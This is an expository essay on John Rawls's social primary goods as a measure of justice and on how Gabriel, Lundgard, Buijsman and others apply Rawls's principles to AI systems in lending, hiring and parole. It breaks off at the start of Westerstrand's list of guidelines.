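# Rawls's primary goods as a measure of AI's distributive effects

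## What primary goods are and why Rawls counts them

Social primary goods are the things a society distributes that citizens need whatever their plans in life: rights and liberties, opportunities, powers of office, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The American political philosopher John Rawls made them the measure of social justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), and he kept reworking his account of them for the rest of his career. In 2022 the philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed judging AI systems in major institutions by the same measure.

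Rawls needed the measure because people disagree about what makes a life good. Suppose one citizen wants to join a religious order and another wants to build a company. An observer would need a standard of the good life to say which of them is doing better, and the two citizens do not share one. Plato, Aristotle and Aquinas held that there is a single rational good, which would supply that standard. Rawls takes the liberal view that free people will go on holding different and even incommensurable ideas of the good, and that none of them is irrational for doing so. They still have to divide the benefits and burdens of cooperation. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Higher-order interests*, explain that nobody can say how to do this fairly without first having a public way to tell how much different people gain from different social arrangements.

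Anderson (2010), in *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice*, separates the metric, which is the kind of good that justice is concerned with, from the rule for distributing that good. Suppose a society of two equally large groups could organise its economy in three ways, and the metric is lifetime income. The first way gives each group 20, the second gives one group 45 and the other 30, and the third gives them 80 and 25. Someone whose rule is strict equality picks the first, someone who wants the worse-off group to have as much as possible picks the second, and someone who wants the largest total picks the third. They disagree about the rule even though they use the same metric and agree on every number. A person can therefore accept primary goods as the metric and reject Rawls's distributive rule, or the reverse, and an objection to one is not necessarily an objection to the other.

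Anderson also sorts the metrics on offer. Some are subjective, such as happiness or the satisfaction of preferences. The objective ones divide into resources, which are external to the person, and functionings, which are states of the person such as literacy or health. Primary goods are resources. (Anderson herself defends a rival metric, capability: what a person is actually able to do or be with the goods they hold.)

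### The five kinds of good

Rawls's mature list has five entries:

1. Basic rights and liberties. These include freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the integrity of the person and the protections of the rule of law. The right to vote is one example.
2. Freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, against a background of varied opportunities. A miner's daughter has this good if she can move to another city, train as a nurse, and later change her mind.
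3. The powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility, such as a judge's power to pass sentence or a manager's power to hire.
4. Income and wealth, which Rawls understands broadly as all-purpose means with an exchange value. Wages and savings count, and so can an entitlement to health care that the state provides.
5. The social bases of self-respect: those features of basic institutions that citizens normally need if they are to have a lively sense of their own worth and pursue their aims with confidence. Equal standing before the law is an example. A rule that made one race sit at the back of the bus would take it away.

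The last entry is the social bases of self-respect, rather than self-respect itself. No government can hand out self-respect, and Rawls does not propose to measure how people feel about themselves. He later admitted that the 1971 text had blurred the attitude with the institutions that support it. The measure counts the institutions, which anyone can check. The same is true of the other primary goods, since an outsider can find out whether a law protects free speech, or what an unskilled worker can expect to earn, without knowing what anybody thinks or feels.

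Health, vigour, intelligence and imagination also help with almost any plan of life. In 1971 Rawls called these natural primary goods and distinguished them from social primary goods because a society's institutions influence them without directly controlling them. For example, a legislature can give everyone a right to an eye test, but it cannot directly control how well they see.

### Why he counts means and not happiness

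A utilitarian, who judges institutions by the total or average satisfaction they produce, will say that goods matter only for what people get out of them, so it would be better to count satisfaction itself. Rawls answers that citizens with conflicting ideas of the good have no common way to judge how well each other's lives are going, still less what those lives are worth, but they can agree on who has the vote and who has what income. This answer does not rest on the difficulty of measuring satisfaction. Rawls thinks that much scepticism about comparing one person's happiness with another's comes from bad philosophy, and that it would be irrational to pursue one end over another merely because it is easier to estimate.

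Rawls also holds people partly responsible for their own wants. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that, on equal incomes, a man content with milk, bread and beans would be far more satisfied than one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls replies that this is not unjust, because people help to form their own tastes. The man with simple tastes has presumably fitted his wants to the income he could expect, and it would be unfair to give him less now to spare the other the consequences of his lack of foresight. Rawls divides responsibility between society, which secures the liberties, the opportunities and a fair share of the means, and individuals, who adjust their aims to what they can expect. The strength of a desire gives nobody a claim, just as, under religious toleration, a believer's intense dislike of a neighbour's worship counts for nothing against the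 neighbour's right to it.

The argument works against claims for expensive wine but is much weaker against claims for insulin, because nobody acquires a chronic illness by cultivating a taste, and a sick person may need far more income than a healthy one to live the same life. Rawls recognized this. In his first full answer, he set special medical needs aside and assumed that everyone's capacities fall within a normal range. He conceded that if the theory could not handle even ordinary medical needs, the idea of primary goods might have to be abandoned. The economist Amartya Sen's best-known objection to the measure is that it overlooks such differences in need.

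### From what people want to what citizens need

In 1971 Rawls argued that a rational person wants primary goods whatever else they want, because more liberty, opportunity and money generally help a person carry out any plan of life. In his 1990 preface to the revised edition, he called this account one of the book's serious weaknesses. It left unclear whether what counts as a primary good depends only on the natural facts of human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person.

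Rawls decided that an ideal of the person was essential to his account of primary goods. In his later view, people have two moral powers. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth doing in life. Primary goods are what people need to develop and exercise these powers as free and equal citizens cooperating over a complete life. Rawls began revising *A Theory of Justice* along these lines in 1975, for the German translation, and gave the fuller statement in *Social unity and primary goods*, first published in 1982.

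Rawls must now justify each item on the list by its connection with the two moral powers. Freedom of conscience lets people work out and revise what they believe. Political liberty and free speech let them apply their sense of justice to the laws they live under. Free choice of occupation lets them act on a change of mind, and offices of responsibility let them use their capacity for self-government. Income helps them pursue almost any end they settle on.

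Anyone who wants to add an item to the list now has to show that people need it as citizens. A survey showing that nearly everybody wants a car would not make cars a primary good, and a hermit who wants no money would not be a reason to remove income. The measure is therefore no longer neutral in the way the 1971 argument seemed to promise, since a person who rejects the ideal of the free and equal citizen loses the main reason to accept the list. Rawls hoped that people of different religions and philosophies could each accept the ideal, because it describes only their political standing, not their whole understanding of themselves. But the ideal still has a large role, because on Rawls's account, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) note in *Artificial Persons*, possession of the two powers is both necessary and sufficient for full and equal membership of society in questions of political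 justice.

### The two principles

Rawls's distributive rule consists of two principles of justice. The first guarantees equal basic liberties. The second has two parts, fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle. Rawls ranks these three requirements in strict order.

| Requirement, in order of priority | Content | Primary goods it mainly governs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal basic liberties | Everyone has the same claim to a fully adequate set of basic liberties, compatible with the same set for all | Basic rights and liberties |
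| Fair equality of opportunity | People of similar ability and willingness have similar prospects of reaching any office or position, whatever their class of origin | Opportunities, including access to occupations and offices |
| Difference principle | Social and economic inequalities must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged | Income and wealth, powers of office, social bases of self-respect |

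The ordering rules out certain trades. A government may not take the vote from a group for repeatedly blocking policies that would speed up growth, even if the growth would make that group richer. Rawls also holds that it may not exempt students from conscription in order to get skilled workers efficiently, because conscription interferes so drastically with equal liberty that only the defence of liberty itself can justify it. The priority holds only where a society could make these liberties effective if it had the political will.

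In a society that meets the prior requirements, all citizens have the same liberties and fair opportunity. Their shares can differ only in income and wealth, powers of office and the social bases of self-respect, so the difference principle compares people mainly by these goods. Rawls often simplifies further by comparing only income and wealth, which avoids having to weigh different goods against each other.

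The difference principle is easiest to understand by starting from equal shares. If pay for demanding work rises above the common level, people train for it and take on responsibility, output grows, and for a while the less well paid gain too. At some point they stop gaining, and any further rise at the top comes at their expense. Rawls's rule is to stop there. In the three-way example above, that is the arrangement with 45 and 30. Moving to 80 and 25 would add 35 to the better-off group by taking 5 from the worse-off group.

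This argument depends heavily on its starting point. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, points out that when Rawls defends the principle as a form of reciprocity, his benchmark is an equal division of income and wealth. He does not start from people's present holdings, which owe much to luck and past injustice and would give some people more bargaining power than others. Improving on the benchmark is not enough. The arrangement with 80 and 25 leaves both groups better off than equal shares of 20, but it fails because another available arrangement would do more for the group with less.

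In the 1990 preface, Rawls writes that the case for the difference principle is less evident than the case for equal liberties and fair opportunity, and is unlikely ever to have the same force. He also expected it to be harder to apply. People can more or less see whether the basic liberties are secure by reading a constitution and watching how it works in practice. But to judge whether an economy's inequalities benefit the least advantaged, they have to draw inferences from complicated social and economic information, which reasonable people will interpret differently.

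### What the principles apply to, and whom they compare

The principles apply to the basic structure, meaning a society's major institutions taken as one system that assigns rights and duties and divides the benefits of cooperation. Rawls includes the constitution, the legal forms of property, the organisation of the economy, and the family in some form. He focuses on the basic structure because it affects people from birth and shapes what they come to hope for. Fair dealing between individuals is also not enough to keep a society fair, because over generations many honest bargains can concentrate wealth in a few hands until people no longer bargain on fair terms. Rawls compares correcting this to the draft in professional basketball, where the weakest teams pick new players first so that the league stays evenly matched.

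Rawls's principles of justice apply only indirectly to churches, firms and universities. A church may not burn heretics, but it may expel them, and nobody expects it to distribute its offices by the difference principle. Rawls deliberately left the boundary of the basic structure vague because he thought a sharp definition might prejudge unforeseen cases.

Rawls argues for his principles by imagining that citizens' representatives agree on them behind a veil of ignorance. The representatives do not know the class, race, sex, talents or conception of the good of the people they act for, so none of them can tailor the terms to suit a particular position. They need primary goods as a measure because they cannot pursue the happiness of people whose values they do not know, but can still try to secure the liberties, opportunities and means that those people will need in any case. Critics, including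 Ronald Dworkin, have objected that a hypothetical contract binds no one. Rawls replies that the agreement is a thought experiment that shows which reasons people already regard as fair. For example, people do not regard someone's being rich as a fair reason for that person to propose rules that favour the rich.

The least advantaged are the social group with the lowest lifetime expectations of primary goods, not the people who have least at a given moment. A cleaner with a steady wage may belong to this group despite having more cash than a medical student who lives on loans but has excellent prospects. In 1971 Rawls suggested two rough ways to identify the group. One takes a social position, such as unskilled worker, and includes everyone with that position's average income and wealth or less. The other includes everyone with less than half the median. Either way, the relevant figure is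 the group's average, and Rawls admitted that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

Who counts as least advantaged depends on the arrangement being examined. The people at the bottom of one economy might be in the middle of another, so Rawls compares the bottom positions in each system and does not track particular people between them. He also does not define the group by race or sex, though he allows that where a society assigns unequal rights or opportunities on such grounds, those positions need examining too.

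The principles can therefore permit a change that leaves particular people worse off. Rawls's example is free trade, which may ruin an industry that depended on tariffs. He holds that free trade is justified, even though the workers in that industry suffer, if it is better from the standpoint of equal citizens or of the least advantaged. He adds that a society should not leave the rigours of free trade unchecked, but must design relief from the same general standpoint rather than that of the one industry.

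## How the goods are combined, and what equal shares can hide

Rawls lists five kinds of good but gives no formula for adding them up. To apply the difference principle, someone has to identify the group with the smallest overall share. This requires an index, which is a single ranking or number that combines a person's holdings of several goods. Two people are easy to rank when one has at least as much of every good as the other and more of at least one. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much each good counts.

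Suppose Anna is a well-paid contractor with no say in the firm where she works. Ben earns less but belongs to a cooperative in which every worker has a vote. They have the same liberties and opportunities. On ten-point scales, Anna has 6 for income and 2 for the social bases of self-respect, while Ben has 4 for income and 5 for the social bases of self-respect.

| Weight on income | Weight on self-respect | Anna | Ben | Worse off |
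|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 | Ben |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 | Anna |

A government would try to raise Ben's pay if it used the weights in the top row, and to improve Anna's standing at work if it used those in the bottom row.

The scores are as open to dispute as the weights. Rashid (2017), in *John Rawls' Primary Goods Approach to Justice*, points out that rights and liberties do not come in units, and that one right may matter much more than another. The length of the scale can also change who is worse off. If self-respect is scored out of 100, so that Anna has 20 and Ben has 50, the weights 0.8 and 0.2 now make Anna worse off, with 8.8 to Ben's 13.2.

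The problem also arises behind the veil of ignorance. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2013), in *The Indexing Problem Part One*, asks how the parties could choose between two principles if one promised more opportunity and the other more wealth. They would need the index before they could agree on a principle.

### Rawls's answers

Rawls thought weighting the goods was less difficult than it looks. Liberties and fair opportunity come first, so the right to vote never has to be weighed against higher pay, and only the goods that people hold unequally need weights. Better-off groups often have more of each of these goods, in which case ranking them requires no weights. The goods must still be weighed for the least advantaged, and Rawls suggests doing this by asking which combination a representative member of that group would rationally prefer. He admits that this relies on intuitive estimates.

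Rashid objects that the procedure is circular, because nobody can take the standpoint of the least advantaged without knowing who they are, and the index was meant to identify them. The objection applies in a case like Anna and Ben's, where whoever picks the representative person has already picked the weights, but not where one group has less of everything.

Rawls also says, in his essay for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), that the parties behind the veil need to settle only the general form of the index and a few constraints, such as the priority of liberty. Constitution-makers and legislators can fill in the rest as they learn more about their society. Rashid thinks this gives up the impartiality that the veil was meant to secure. That seems too strong, because Rawls's imagined legislators learn general facts about the economy but not their own place in it. But because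 Rawls left the details for later, he never supplied the weights, and anyone who wants to use his measure has to find them elsewhere.

### Whose weights?

The philosopher Richard Arneson argued in 1990 that the weights in an index of primary goods can come from only two places, and that a follower of Rawls should dislike both. If officials impose one set of weights on everybody, they enforce a view of what is good for people, whatever those people think. If the weights follow each person's preferences, the index starts to measure how satisfied people are with what they have, which Rawls wanted to avoid.

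Suppose Anna's own weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and Ben's are 0.4 and 0.6. Each then prefers their own bundle, so an official who ranks the bundles has to overrule at least one of them.

The economist John Roemer replied that there might be an index that respects each person's preferences without measuring satisfaction, but he did not produce one. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, shows where to look for it. He considers three conditions on an index:

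1. If a person is indifferent between two bundles, the index treats them as equally well off with either.
2. The index uses only the order of a person's preferences and ignores how happy they are or how strongly they feel.
3. Apart from the bundle itself, the index uses only the level of satisfaction that the person gets from it.

He proves that only a useless index can meet all three conditions, one that counts everyone as equally well off in every situation. One condition must therefore be dropped. Dropping the first leads to Arneson's official view of the good, and dropping the second leads to measuring satisfaction. Dropping the third offers a solution, which Fleurbaey calls the fairness approach. The index can then take account of what a person would accept in exchange for their present bundle.

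For example, an evaluator could fix self-respect at 5 and ask each person what income, combined with that level of self-respect, they would find exactly as good as what they have now. Anna's answer is 5.25 and Ben's is 4, so Ben is worse off. This method respects both people's preferences without comparing their happiness. But if the evaluator fixes self-respect at 2 instead, Anna's answer is 6 and Ben's is 8.5, so Anna is worse off. The method therefore avoids Arneson's dilemma, but someone still has to choose the reference level and defend the choice as fair.

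It might seem safer to do without weights and compare people only where one has more of everything. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2013), in *Liberal Resourcism*, show that even this leads to contradiction if the index also defers to each person's own view of their good. Anna and Ben's preferences are enough to produce one:

1. Anna is better off with (6, 2) than with (4.1, 5.1), because she prefers it.
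2. Anna with (4.1, 5.1) is better off than Ben with (4, 5), because she has more of both goods.
3. Ben is better off with (4, 5) than with (6.1, 2.1), because he prefers it.
4. Ben with (6.1, 2.1) is better off than Anna with (6, 2), because he has more of both goods.

It follows that Anna with (6, 2) is better off than Anna with (6, 2), which is a contradiction. Tungodden and Vallentyne can avoid it only by leaving a broad range of bundles unranked.

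Allan Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, had already accepted gaps of this kind. He holds that Rawls gives no adequate directions for building the index, and he restates the difference principle without one, using a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities that leaves some pairs unranked. Gibbard also shows that the difference principle, applied only to income, conflicts with the Pareto principle, which says that one arrangement is better than another if everyone prefers it. Suppose everyone would rather work four days a week for less pay. An income-only rule still favours five days if the lowest incomes are higher that way. Rawls replied that he did not think this a serious problem, because the Pareto principle has only a subordinate place in his theory.

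If the ranking must be complete, the only ordinal indexes of several goods that fit Rawls's argument are crude ones, which give some goods vastly more weight than others. For example, an index might rank people by income and use self-respect only to rank those whose incomes are equal.

Sen suggests relying on the judgements that every reasonable set of weights supports. If everyone agreed that income deserves a weight above 0.6, they could agree that Ben is worse off without agreeing on the exact figure. Brun and Tungodden's *Non-welfaristic theories of justice* (2004) shows that this does not remove the conflict with the Pareto principle. Sen's approach is still useful in practice, because an evaluator can publish the range of weights over which a verdict holds. Rawls called the index a moral and practical problem, and did not expect economists to discover the right weights through better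 measurement.

### Leisure and lost work

Rawls later considered adding leisure to the index. The economist Richard Musgrave had pointed out that an index without it favours people who could earn more but prefer free time. Their low incomes make them look disadvantaged, and people who work long hours end up supporting them.

In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls suggests including leisure in the index of primary goods. If the standard working day is eight hours, a full-time worker has sixteen hours of leisure and a person who does no work has twenty-four. Rawls proposes counting the extra eight hours as equal in value to the primary goods of the least advantaged people who work a standard day. A person who surfs all day off Malibu is then no worse off than the lowest-paid full-time worker and has no claim to public support.

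Applied mechanically, the rule would be very hard on someone who had lost a job. Suppose the lowest-paid full-time workers earn $20,000 a year, and one of them is laid off when her employer installs software that does her work. The index would credit her with eight hours of leisure a day, worth as much as her previous share, and would show no loss.

Rawls does not accept that result. He adds that if the index includes leisure, society must make sure that fruitful work is generally available. In a passage that the philosopher Paul Gomberg quotes, he also lists involuntary unemployment with illness and accident among the misfortunes that shape people's prospects. He expects the people worst hit by such misfortunes to often be among the least advantaged. The sensible reading is that leisure counts only for people who turn down suitable work.

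This makes the measure harder to apply. An official can look up whether someone has a job, but now also has to find out why an unemployed person is out of work and judge what work they can reasonably be expected to take. A bookkeeper who refuses a warehouse job at half her old pay could be classed either as choosing not to work or as unable to find suitable work.

### Sen's objection

Even if people agreed on all the weights, two people with the same goods would get the same score, though one might be able to do far less with those goods than the other.

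In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagines a disabled person who gets less satisfaction than others from any given income. A utilitarian may give this person less money, because an extra dollar produces more satisfaction elsewhere. Someone who wants to equalise satisfaction will give the person more. The difference principle gives neither more nor less because of the disability, which Sen thinks is hard on the disabled person. Rawls had defended setting such cases aside because the pity and anxiety they arouse can distract our moral perception. Sen answers that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake.

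Sen also argues that the problem extends beyond a few hard cases. People's needs vary with their health, the climate, where they live, the work they do and their body size, which affects what they spend on food and clothes. He finds an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's measure, meaning that it treats goods as valuable in themselves and ignores their relation to the person who has them. Suppose two people each have $20,000 a year, and one of them spends $7,000 of it on a wheelchair and adapted transport. Their shares are equal on the index, although one has $13,000 left for everything else and may still be unable to get into many buildings in town.

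Measuring satisfaction would not solve this, because the disabled person may be naturally cheerful or may have learned to expect little. Sen therefore proposes looking at capabilities: whether the person can move about, get enough to eat and take part in the life of the community.

Rawls conceded part of this. In a note to the 1982 essay, he says that the special medical needs he had set aside will probably require a different or more comprehensive notion than primary goods, and that Sen's basic capabilities may prove an essential complement. He later argued that when illness or accident temporarily puts people below the normal range of capacities, a legislature can provide the care that restores them to full participation in society. This is a good answer for a broken leg, but it doesn't help much with lifelong blindness, which treatment may not cure.

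His other reply is that citizens must be able to apply and check a measure of justice in public. Lundgard (2020) explains the reasoning in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*. A measure that is sensitive to people's differences needs a great deal of information about them, some of it private, and comparisons become unclear when the standard varies with each person's circumstances. A tax office can check a person's income much more easily than it can check what that person is able to do with it.

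That is a real drawback, but it varies from one capability to another. Anyone can see whether a wheelchair user can get into a polling station, but it is much harder to establish whether someone can appear in public without shame. Capabilities also have to be weighed against each other, so switching to Sen's measure does not avoid the index problem.

### Two cases from machine learning

Researchers working on fair machine learning often treat fairness as a matter of allocating some resource, and several have borrowed from Rawls. Lundgard argues that Sen's objection applies to what they choose to count, and offers two cases.

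In the first, a job platform uses an algorithm to pick promising candidates and send them timed tests. Lundgard supposes that its designers correct for past discrimination by sending more tests to members of legally protected groups. The system looks fair if judged by the number of tests sent. But many such tests do not work with screen readers, which turn web pages into speech or braille, so a blind applicant may be unable to finish them, however many the platform sends.

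This is a thought experiment, and nobody counted the tests or the applicants who failed to complete them. As background, Lundgard cites official figures showing that 19% of American adults with a disability had a job in 2018, compared with 66% of those without a disability. The figures do not measure how much hiring software contributes to this gap.

The problem in this case is mostly that test invitations are used as a proxy for opportunity, because an invitation is not itself a primary good. Rawls asks for fair opportunity, and a blind accountant who cannot open the test has worse prospects than a sighted accountant of the same ability. An evaluator would see this by comparing their chances of being hired. But Rawls's requirement is mainly about class of origin, and he set disability aside. To apply it here, the evaluator has to ask what each applicant can do with the opportunity offered,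 which is very close to Sen's question.

Lundgard's other case starts from a real system. Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) worked on the kind of software that suggests the next word as a person types. Such software tends to predict Standard American English better than African-American English, because the training data contain less of the latter. The researchers treated predictive accuracy as the resource and applied a version of the difference principle, which favours the model that does best for the group it serves worst. If one model scored 40% and 20% for the two groups and another scored 35% and 28%, the rule would choose the second. (These percentages are invented.)

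Lundgard doubts that higher accuracy is always a benefit. Some speakers of African-American English may welcome it, since phones often mark their words as misspelled. Others may use the dialect partly to set themselves apart from the dominant language, and may find a phone product that imitates it insulting or stereotyping. Hashimoto and colleagues tested their system on anonymous online workers, whom they asked to act as if they spoke one variety or the other. They did not record who the workers were, so the test cannot show what actual speakers of African-American English want.

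The measure here, predictive accuracy, is even further from Rawls, since it is on none of his lists. Its main attraction is that it is a single number, which makes it clear who has least and avoids the index problem. Lundgard accepts that the researchers departed from Rawls by using the difference principle without the two requirements that come before it, and by replacing a broad list of goods with one narrow quantity. He concludes that they misapplied the theory, and leaves open whether the theory itself is flawed. He would prefer to choose measures through a democratic process that includes the people affected. Blind applicants could have told the platform about the tests, and speakers of African-American English could have said whether they wanted the suggestions.

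Lundgard also questions whether a theory of justice for a whole society belongs in the design of a texting app. Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society, and word suggestions on a phone are far from that. A hiring system that controls access to a large share of a region's jobs is much closer.

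## Gabriel's argument for judging AI systems by this measure

Rawls said little about where technology fits into the basic structure. *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology three times, and the parties behind the veil of ignorance do not know what level of technology their society has reached. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI now helps to run major institutions, and that principles of justice therefore apply to its use in them.

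### From institutions to AI systems

The argument has five steps:

1. Major institutions are sociotechnical systems, meaning that people and technology together determine how they work.
2. AI increasingly shapes some of these institutions, such as courts, welfare offices and banks.
3. Principles of distributive justice apply to practices that maintain background justice, and to practices that profoundly affect people's life chances.
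4. Some AI systems now do both.
5. Principles of distributive justice therefore apply to those systems.

Gabriel argues that AI changes the practices in which it is used. This is a reply to an objection to step 1, that software is only a tool, like a filing cabinet, and that justice concerns the officials who use it. Gabriel borrows an example from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. An engineer can study a bridge without changing it, but a lender that labels a customer a risk charges her more for the loan, and the higher price makes her more likely to default.

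Background justice means the conditions that keep individual choices from compounding into unjust inequality. Gabriel argues that scoring systems in credit, insurance and social services now affect these conditions, because they use people's past choices to set the options those people have later. Someone who misses two payments may get a low score and then pay more for loans and insurance, which makes the next payment harder to meet.

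The effect on life chances is easier to see. Courts use risk scores in bail and parole decisions, public agencies use algorithms to decide who qualifies for welfare or public housing, and job sites use them to choose which vacancies to show each person.

Gabriel supports steps 2 and 4 with examples but does not estimate how much any of these systems changes outcomes, so the conclusion has to be shown case by case. If a parole board ignores a risk score, the software that produced it has no effect on anyone's life chances.

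### Four demands

Gabriel derives four demands from Rawls's theory. One is publicity, which requires that citizens be able to know and accept the grounds on which powerful institutions treat them. This counts against secret formulas for hiring and credit. It also means that an organisation cannot justify using AI in these settings by private goals, such as profit, alone. Gabriel infers that developers have a duty to test their systems before release and to explain in non-technical language how well they perform.

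Equal basic liberties include the protections of the rule of law, under which officials must apply rules impartially. A parole system that gives black prisoners higher risk scores than white prisoners with the same record is as objectionable as a prejudiced official. Rawls allowed that the list of liberties depends partly on a society's technology, and Gabriel suggests that it may now need to include a right to privacy, to protect people from invasive surveillance and manipulation.

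Fair equality of opportunity requires more than hiding race or sex from the software that ranks applicants. If poor children went to worse schools, a university that treats every application identically will pass that disadvantage on, so Gabriel wants designers to look for ways to counteract it. He counts race and sex among the accidents of birth that should not affect people's prospects, which goes beyond Rawls's emphasis on class of origin. He also admits a possible conflict with the basic liberties, because a university that adjusts scores until groups have similar outcomes may no longer be treating individuals consistently.

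The remaining demand concerns the worst-off, and primary goods matter most as a measure here. Gabriel names income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect, but he does not propose an index for combining them, so anyone who applies his argument still has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Two tests for the worst-off

Gabriel draws two tests from the difference principle. A technology fails the first if it makes the worst-off worse off in absolute terms, however efficient it is. It passes the second, stricter test only if no alternative design would make the worst-off better off.

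Suppose a bank is choosing between three designs for software that approves loans, and someone has already settled the weights for an index of primary goods. The worst-off group now stands at 10 on that index.

| Design | Worst-off group | Average | No-worsening test | Best-design test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 30 | Fails | Fails |
| B | 12 | 24 | Passes | Fails |
| C | 14 | 20 | Passes | Passes |

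A bank would choose A if it wanted the highest average. If it wanted to show that it had helped poor customers, it could choose B and truthfully report that they had gained, but B fails the best-design test because C would do more for poor customers.

It is hard for an outsider to check whether a system passes this test. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, point out that an auditor can tell from the shares alone whether they are equal, but must compare them with feasible alternatives to tell whether the smallest share is as large as possible. If the bank never develops C, it can present B as the best design available, so an auditor would need the power to ask what else the bank could have built.

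The list of alternatives also determines whether the no-worsening test is needed. If the list includes leaving things as they are, the best-design test already rules out A, because the worst-off have 10 now and would have 9 under A. If the bank compares only new designs, and all of them leave the worst-off below 10, the least bad design would pass the best-design test, so the no-worsening test is needed to block it.

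Gabriel does not settle who the worst-off are. He refers in one place to the least advantaged member "of that system" and in another to the most disadvantaged member of society. These can be different people. Suppose the figures in the table describe the poorest loan applicants, and that people too poor to apply are at 6. Under C, the bank approves more applicants and covers the extra defaults by raising fees on basic accounts, which lowers the non-applicants to 5. C passes both tests among applicants but fails the no-worsening test for society as a whole.

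Rawls's definition of the least advantaged favours looking at society as a whole. But one bank's software may affect society's poorest group too little for anyone to detect, while its effect on applicants shows up in the bank's own records. An evaluator could reasonably report both effects, and treat harm to people outside the system as a reason to reject a design that looks good for those within it.

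On either reading, the worst-off have to be a group, as they are for Rawls. If the tests applied to the single unluckiest borrower, almost no lending would pass, because there are always borrowers who default and end up worse off than if the bank had refused them.

### Why not pay compensation later?

A government might let the bank use design A and tax the gains. If the two groups are the same size, an average of 30 means the better-off group has 51 and the worst-off group has 9. Moving 10 from the first group to the second would leave the better-off with 41 and the worst-off with 19, well above the 14 the worst-off would get under C.

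Gabriel accepts that redistribution is an important part of justice, but denies that private innovation followed by redistribution is enough. He argues that some chances to prevent inequality exist only while people are designing a system, and that money cannot make up for every loss. His main example is the loss of self-respect. He cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who found that marginalised people have to hand over more data when they claim public benefits, and that agencies then use the data to single them out for extra scrutiny. A later payment would not change the fact that the agencies had treated them as suspects.

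This reply is strong where a system affects people's standing and weaker where it affects only their income. If the figures in the table were dollars, and the government would reliably make the transfer, A with a tax would be better for the worst-off than C. Gabriel would then need to show that the transfer was unlikely, or that the design did some harm that money could not repair.

### Choosing a metric for one algorithm

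Gabriel does not say what an engineer should optimise, but Buijsman (2023) uses Rawls to answer that question for individual algorithms in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*. Developers have many statistical measures of fairness and usually cannot satisfy all of them. For example, if men earn more than women, a bank cannot give both groups loans equally often and also have them default equally often.

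Demographic parity, which here means giving two groups loans at the same rate, can harm the poorer group that a bank wants to help. In a substantial number of the simulations that Buijsman cites, that group ended up worse off because the bank reached parity by lending to people who could not repay. He concludes that lenders should concentrate on false positives, which here are loans that the borrower cannot afford, because these have the largest effect on the welfare of the worst-off. In medical diagnosis, he expects missed illnesses to matter more. Where a decision controls access to jobs or education, fair equality of opportunity takes priority, and he recommends measures based on parity.

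In a study of mortgage data, Leying Zou and Warut Khern-am-nuai trained a model to be less biased. The gap in approval rates shrank from 17.4% to 1.46%, and the number of approved black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494. But the overall false-positive rate also rose by 362%. Buijsman thinks it plausible that black applicants lost more from unaffordable loans than they gained from access to credit, but the study did not report enough to determine whether they did.

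Buijsman's method and Gabriel's best-design test both compare designs by what happens to the worst-off. Buijsman refers to "absolute welfare" rather than primary goods, and in practice looks at whatever the algorithm distributes, such as loans or health. That is easier to measure than an index of primary goods, but it leaves out things such as whether rejected applicants got an explanation. Buijsman also acknowledges that the false-positive rate is only a proxy for welfare, because a bank could lower it by refusing nearly everyone.

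Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, concede that the earlier paper defended choosing Rawls over other theories only by citing his influence. They also warn against expecting one metric to capture a whole conception of fairness. For example, a company that filled its jobs by lottery would achieve demographic parity, but few people would call that a fair way to hire.

### Do the principles reach algorithms and firms?

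Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, objects that Rawls's principles are for things like a constitution, and that applying them directly to the outputs of a machine-learning model is too big a jump. Silva adds that the worst-off in the difference principle are those with the least income or wealth, whereas researchers on AI bias usually focus on race and gender. Amazon, for example, built a recruiting tool that rated CVs from one to five stars and favoured men, because most of the past recruits in its training data were men. On Silva's reading, Rawls's principles could permit leaving such a bias in place if removing it would not bring society as a whole closer to justice.

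The point about the difference principle is correct, and it is a good objection to researchers who use that principle alone to assess racial or gender bias. It is a weaker objection to Gabriel, who would judge the Amazon tool by fair equality of opportunity. Silva acknowledges that Gabriel argues, rather than assumes, that AI belongs in the basic structure. Silva would rather start from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who analyses how some social groups hold power over others. Silva also values Young's emphasis on meetings where people compare their experiences. A single parole refusal looks like bad luck, but people who compare many similar refusals may find that the system is biased. An evaluator applying Gabriel's tests could also use such meetings to find out who is worse off and why.

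Buijsman answers the worry about scope by arguing that firms are part of society, so a society cannot live up to Rawls's principles if only its government follows them. This goes further than Rawls did. Gabriel's claim is narrower than Buijsman's because it covers only AI that has become part of a major institution or practice.

Many such systems belong to private companies, and philosophers disagree about whether companies can be part of the basic structure. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, describes two positions. On the coercive account, the basic structure includes only institutions backed by legal force, which excludes private corporations. On the profound-effects account, any institution with a deep enough influence on people's lives can belong to it. Rawls's own statements on this question partly contradict each other. Westerstrand takes the broader view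 and applies the principles to every organisation that provides or deploys AI.

Her guidelines follow Rawls's order of priority:

1. AI systems must not threaten anyone's basic liberties.
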